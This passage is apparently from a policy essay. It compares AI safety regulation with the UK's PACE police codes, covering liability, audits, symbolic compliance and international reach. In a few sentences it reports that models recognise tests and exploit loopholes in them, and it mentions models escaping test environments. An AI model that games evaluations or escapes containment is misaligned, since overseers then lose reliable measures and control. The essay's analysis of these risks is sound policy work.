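Very large fines can discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes. A regulator could reduce the fine for a company that reports promptly and increase it for one that hides a breach. It should also be able to act against the executive responsible, because a company's shareholders, not its executives, pay its fines.

### Civil claims and compliance as a defence

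Someone harmed by an AI model might sue the developer for carelessness. The claimant would generally have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. A code can help a court decide what counted as reasonable care, even if it creates no new right to sue. PACE gives the police codes this kind of force.

California's SB 813 is similar. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an auditor's check of that model against such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

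Suppose the code required developers to limit which staff could copy a model's weights, and criminals stole a model and used it to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sued the developer, it would still have to prove its whole case, including that poor security led to the theft. But it could use the code as evidence of what careful developers do, instead of establishing this from scratch. The developer could reply that it had used a different method that was just as safe.

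Under the original SB 813, certification by a private body could have protected developers in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a bill tracker's summary. The final law has no such protection.

There is a reasonable case for treating compliance as a defence. A developer that has followed public rules and passed a demanding audit cannot predict what a jury will think of its precautions years later, when everyone knows what went wrong. In a voluntary scheme, legal protection may also be a company's main reason to hire a strict auditor.

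But a complete defence would give a company no reason to do more than the code's minimum. Developers often know about dangers in their models that the drafters did not foresee. A code written in 2025 might well have failed to require that tests be isolated, and a developer could then have used its compliance as a defence after a break-in. If the company also paid the auditor, it would in effect be buying immunity, and victims would bear the losses from every gap in the code.

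A partial defence would keep most of the benefit. Courts could treat compliance with a rule as good evidence of care about the danger it addresses, unless the company knew the rule was inadequate or had withheld information from the auditor.

Developers may also escape these claims by passing liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that large technology companies have far too much freedom to do this, and that the organisations are often less able to spot or prevent harm. If a developer's contract makes the hospital pay for the developer's own breach, the code will put little pressure on the developer. Legislators could make such terms unenforceable. The committee also heard that people often do not know when AI has affected them, so some will never think of suing.

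### Symbolic compliance

An organisation complies symbolically when it adopts visible signs of obedience, such as a policy, a committee or a training course, without changing the conduct the rule governs. Police forces have done something like this with vulnerable adults. Nearly everyone officers record as vulnerable now gets an appropriate adult, but officers probably fail to record most of the people who need one.

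*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a similar problem in technology companies. It reviewed 161 studies of people who work on "responsible AI", a field that includes fairness and privacy as well as safety. The work had become more professional and routine, and companies had adopted more guidelines, software tools and documentation. But staff often still lacked training and support from their employers, and the tools often did not suit the companies' products. Deng, Balayn and colleagues want regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance.

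The review does not concentrate on frontier safety frameworks, and most of its evidence comes from what staff told researchers. Of the studies, 106 used interviews, but only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them about it. Interviews can miss what happens in practice. In police research, some custody officers told Dehaghani about refusing to detain people, but she never saw it happen. Researchers would probably learn a lot by spending months inside an AI company's safety team.

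California's new laws could encourage symbolic compliance. They define a covered audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. A company could have excellent procedures on paper and still run a dangerous model. An earlier draft of SB 813 covered audits of the AI model itself, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis.

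An enforcer should measure what a company's safety controls do. It could count how often the safety officer refused or delayed something and how often executives overruled those decisions, instead of checking that the company has a safety officer. It could rerun a random sample of the company's tests and compare the results. It could also plant harmless faults, such as an unauthorised internet connection in a test environment, and time how long the company's monitoring took to find them. For real incidents, it could record the time between the first internal warning and the report to the regulator, and whether the company or an outsider noticed the problem first.

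Companies would learn to do well on any fixed measure. A safety officer could refuse a few trivial requests each year to pad the total, so the regulator would have to read some of the refusals as well as count them. It would also have to keep changing the faults it planted. The regulator should be especially careful with low numbers of reported incidents because, like the police figures on vulnerable adults, they may depend on how hard people look. An AI company that reports far fewer near misses than its rivals may be safer, or it may not be looking for them, and an inspector should find out which before the regulator rewards it.

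## Where does the comparison with policing fail?

### Public bodies and private companies

The police can hold a suspect only because PACE lets them, and in return PACE requires them to keep a custody record. An AI company needs no special permission to train a model, so a legislature has to restrict something the company is already free to do. The company can respond by keeping a product out of the country or moving its research abroad. It can also lose business to rivals if the rules slow it down, a risk police forces don't face. Parliament could impose PACE on 43 forces without worrying that any would leave, so lawmakers can learn little from the Act's survival about how companies would react to a similar code.

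Competition also gives companies a reason to want a common code, because a safety rule puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to follow it too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of AI safety rules, describes a case where the outcome depended on one company's choice. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at finding weaknesses in software to release publicly, and gave it only to vetted organisations. No authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and a competitor with the same model might have sold it to everyone.

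The binding duties that companies already accept in California and the EU suggest that the threat to leave mainly constrains small markets acting alone.

### What a legislature could offer

The police accepted new safeguards as part of a package that also gave them wider powers. AI companies already have the powers they need, so a legislature has to offer them something else. The main candidates are uniform rules, legal certainty and limits on liability.

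The uniform rules that the FRONTIER Act would provide come closest to what the police received. Senators have been working on a similar exchange. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws. In return, companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models. The negotiators had not published the text or decided who would run the safety tests.

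The public need not lose much from this offer if the national rules are at least as strict as the state laws they replace. A temporary override, like the three-year one that Roll Call reported in June, would also let Congress renegotiate if the safeguards proved weak, whereas Parliament set no end date when it gave the police their powers.

Legal certainty has become more valuable to companies because the American government has shown it can act without a safety law. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 three days earlier. A company that can lose its foreign customers that quickly has a reason to prefer a statute with published criteria. Under the Senate draft, it could also go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its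 model.

Limits on liability are a much worse bargain for the public. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a 2026 bill also known as SB 3444, covered disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property. A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it had published and followed a safety protocol, had published a report on the model, and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as tests and thresholds, and the developer could redact it to protect trade secrets.

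OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities usually holds a company responsible whatever its state of mind. The bill stalled on 22 May, when the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the state enacted SB 315, with its yearly audit.

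Wider police powers had a public purpose, and officers had to justify many uses of them in writing. But a liability limit takes compensation away from the people the safety rules are meant to protect. The police bodies also broadly agreed on the powers they wanted, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois, so an offer that wins over one company may put off another.

American legislators have so far passed AI laws mainly by asking for less. CSIS found that the final version of New York's RAISE Act had lost its ban on releasing high-risk models and its requirement for outside evaluation. PACE, by contrast, gained safeguards between its first Bill and its second. A bargain over AI is therefore possible, at least in the United States, but it is likely to be harder to reach and less fair than the police precedent suggests.

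### Courts that rarely see the work

Criminal courts routinely hear about police interviews, and the defendant has a lawyer and a strong reason to look for breaches of the code. Over the years, officers learned from rulings such as *Samuel* and *Walsh* which breaches could lose them a conviction. No court regularly hears how a company tested a model, and the people a bad test puts at risk may not know the test took place. Lawmakers therefore cannot expect judges to enforce or interpret an AI code as they did with PACE.

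The difference in enforcement is smaller than it looks, because judges never examined most police interviews either. The lack of judicial interpretation is more serious. If a code requires "adequate" safeguards, someone has to decide what that means in real cases and give reasons. A regulator could do this by publishing its decisions, but with only a handful of companies to regulate, it might take years to build a useful body of them.

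A civil claim after an accident would bring some testing records into court. This is another reason to be wary of limits on liability, which could prevent such claims, the only way judges might see those records.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A wrongful conviction usually harms one person or a few people. A court can quash it and the state can compensate the victims, although neither could give Judith Ward back her 18 years in prison. A single AI catastrophe could kill thousands of people, so the Confait case cannot justify waiting for a scandal before making rules on catastrophic risk.

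When disasters are rare, lawmakers also lack a kind of evidence that they had about policing in the 1980s. The police hold so many people that researchers could count requests for a solicitor before and after a change in the code. Suppose a safety rule halves the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. The rule is worth $500 million a year on average. Yet the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is about 90% without the rule and 95% with it, so lawmakers could infer almost nothing from such a decade about whether the rule worked.

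Regulators would have to rely on smaller failures, such as models escaping from test environments. The incidents of 2026 offer some reassurance, because a company can replace stolen passwords and rebuild a server. If most serious dangers appear first in mild forms, a legislature can learn from them much as it learned from police research. But some dangers may give little warning. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon the first time they ask.

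Acting early can still entrench ineffective rules, but waiting is worse when the harm it causes is irreversible. A legislature can repeal a useless rule, though it may be slow to do so.

### What people already knew in 1981

The Royal Commission did not need new science to work out that a suspect should have sleep, food, a lawyer and an accurate record of the interview. People who test advanced AI models still disagree about much more basic questions. Bengio and colleagues report that models recognise tests and now more often exploit loopholes in them. A good score may therefore reflect a flaw in the test.

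Even a well-designed measure can become unreliable as models improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In May 2026 METR added a figure for an early version of Mythos and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. It had no figures for several other recent models, and each evaluation takes at least a week or two. A code that set a safety limit in these units would have needed revising almost immediately.

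This is a strong objection to detailed rules on what a test must prove, but a much weaker one to rules on matters that people do understand, such as isolating test computers, keeping logs and protecting model weights. Police knowledge was also incomplete, as officers' ploys to keep suspects from seeing solicitors later showed.

There is also some agreement on what companies should do. CSIS compared nine laws, bills, codes and proposals on frontier AI and found four duties in all of them: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. This is limited evidence of a consensus, because many of the same companies and experts worked on several of the nine. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, co-wrote California's 2025 expert report and was vice-chair of a group that drafted part of the EU's code. CSIS calls the shared measures a "minimum common denominator". They require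 a company to assess its risks but don't specify how good the assessment has to be.

### Ten years at the current pace

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of how capable AI models are. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The table applies that rate to the time that several legal steps have taken or would take.

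| Legal step | Time | Rise in the top score at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| From the Confait appeal judgment to the first PACE codes | Just over 10 years | About 140 points |
| From the first codes to the rewritten rules on legal advice | Just over 5 years | About 70 points |
| From enactment of the FRONTIER Act to its first frameworks and audits | 1 year | 14 points |
| From the draft of the 2022 stop-and-search code to its approval | About 3 months | 3 to 4 points |
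| From the making of the October 2013 order to its taking effect | 11 days | Less than half a point |

The first figure is about four times the entire gain between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5. Nobody can sensibly project a two-year trend over ten years, so the figure gives only a sense of scale. It still rules out PACE's timetable as a model for AI law.

The speed of change in AI is also a problem after a law has passed. The police codes could keep the same eight hours of rest because suspects need as much sleep in 2026 as they did in 1986. The American AI laws, by contrast, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that comes from a 2023 executive order. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 put only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above it. Those three score between 138 and 147 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April, scores 162.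 Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so the list may well be incomplete. If it is roughly right, the threshold already misses some of the most capable models.

Some rules, however, stay current despite fast progress. A company can report a break-in within 72 hours whether its model scores 150 or 200. The last two rows also show that officials can revise a statutory code within weeks or months once the Act is in place. Speed is therefore a good reason to keep technical figures out of a statute and not to wait ten years for one, but a poor reason to have no code.

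### Borders and published weights

Parliament could bind every police force in England and Wales with one Act, but no legislature has that reach over AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, and that such models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. They could become part of the British economy without their developers ever dealing with a British regulator.

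American companies have only a short lead. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157 on Epoch AI's index, roughly the level OpenAI's best models had reached in March. A country that delayed its own companies by a year could therefore find a foreign model of similar ability already on sale.

A government can also prevent foreign regulators from inspecting a model. The American export controls of June covered foreigners in general, which would include British and European officials. The restrictions did not shut everyone out for long, since British government testers were working with Mythos 5 by late July, but their access evidently depends on the American government's decisions.

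Legislators can recover some of this lost control. A large market such as the EU can require foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there. Governments can also accept compliance with each other's rules. Under the Illinois liability bill, a developer with a suitable protocol could have qualified for protection by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

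Such recognition works only if the rules cover the same dangers, and they do not now. CSIS notes that the EU's code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not it hurts anyone. Companies could therefore have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face to the EU, if the EU's rules cover the model, but not to California.

Published model weights are harder to regulate. A regulator can set conditions before a company in its jurisdiction publishes them. After publication, or if the company is abroad, the regulator can act only against people who host or use copies. Police law offers no guidance on this, because officers cannot copy their powers of arrest and give them to others.

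### Medicines, aviation and nuclear power

Daniel Didech, who sponsored Illinois's new AI law in the state House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. According to the Daily Herald, he argued that governments had responded to each by "building safeguards" rather than banning it or leaving it alone. Industries like these resemble AI more closely than policing does on several of the points above, because private companies sell dangerous products across borders.

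Medicines are the best guide to checks before release. In Britain, thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, came off the market in late 1961. Compulsory licensing began in 1971, so Britain again took about ten years to get from scandal to working law. In the meantime, drug companies agreed not to sell new medicines against the safety advice of an outside expert committee. The United States already required evidence of safety before sale, under a law passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people in 1937. An official there who was not satisfied with the evidence kept thalidomide off the general market.

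Unlike a drug, however, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. A licence to sell would also not address the dangers of models that companies use only internally. Davies and Smakman recommend monitoring AI after release as well as before, but found that this had not worked particularly well in some other sectors, partly for lack of resources. They also warn against telling a safety regulator to promote innovation, because in medicines and finance such goals could compromise safety without much benefit to the public.

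Aviation is a better guide than policing to regulating across borders and learning from incidents. Countries share minimum standards under a treaty signed in 1944, and official accident investigations aim to prevent the next crash, leaving blame to the courts. But aviation has also had trouble with companies checking themselves. The American regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. They could not do the same with an AI model once thousands of people had downloaded its weights.

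Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a bargain over liability. A British operator needs a licence before it builds or runs a plant. It must compensate victims of an accident even if it was not at fault, but only up to a fixed limit, and it must have insurance or other funds to pay them. This bargain is far better for the public than the Illinois bill, under which victims of a disaster would have had to prove intention or recklessness if the developer had followed its own protocol.

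The nuclear model fails on detection. Power stations are few and very large, and inspectors can account for the fuel. But a thief can copy an AI model's weights onto a few disks without removing the original, so nothing would be missing.
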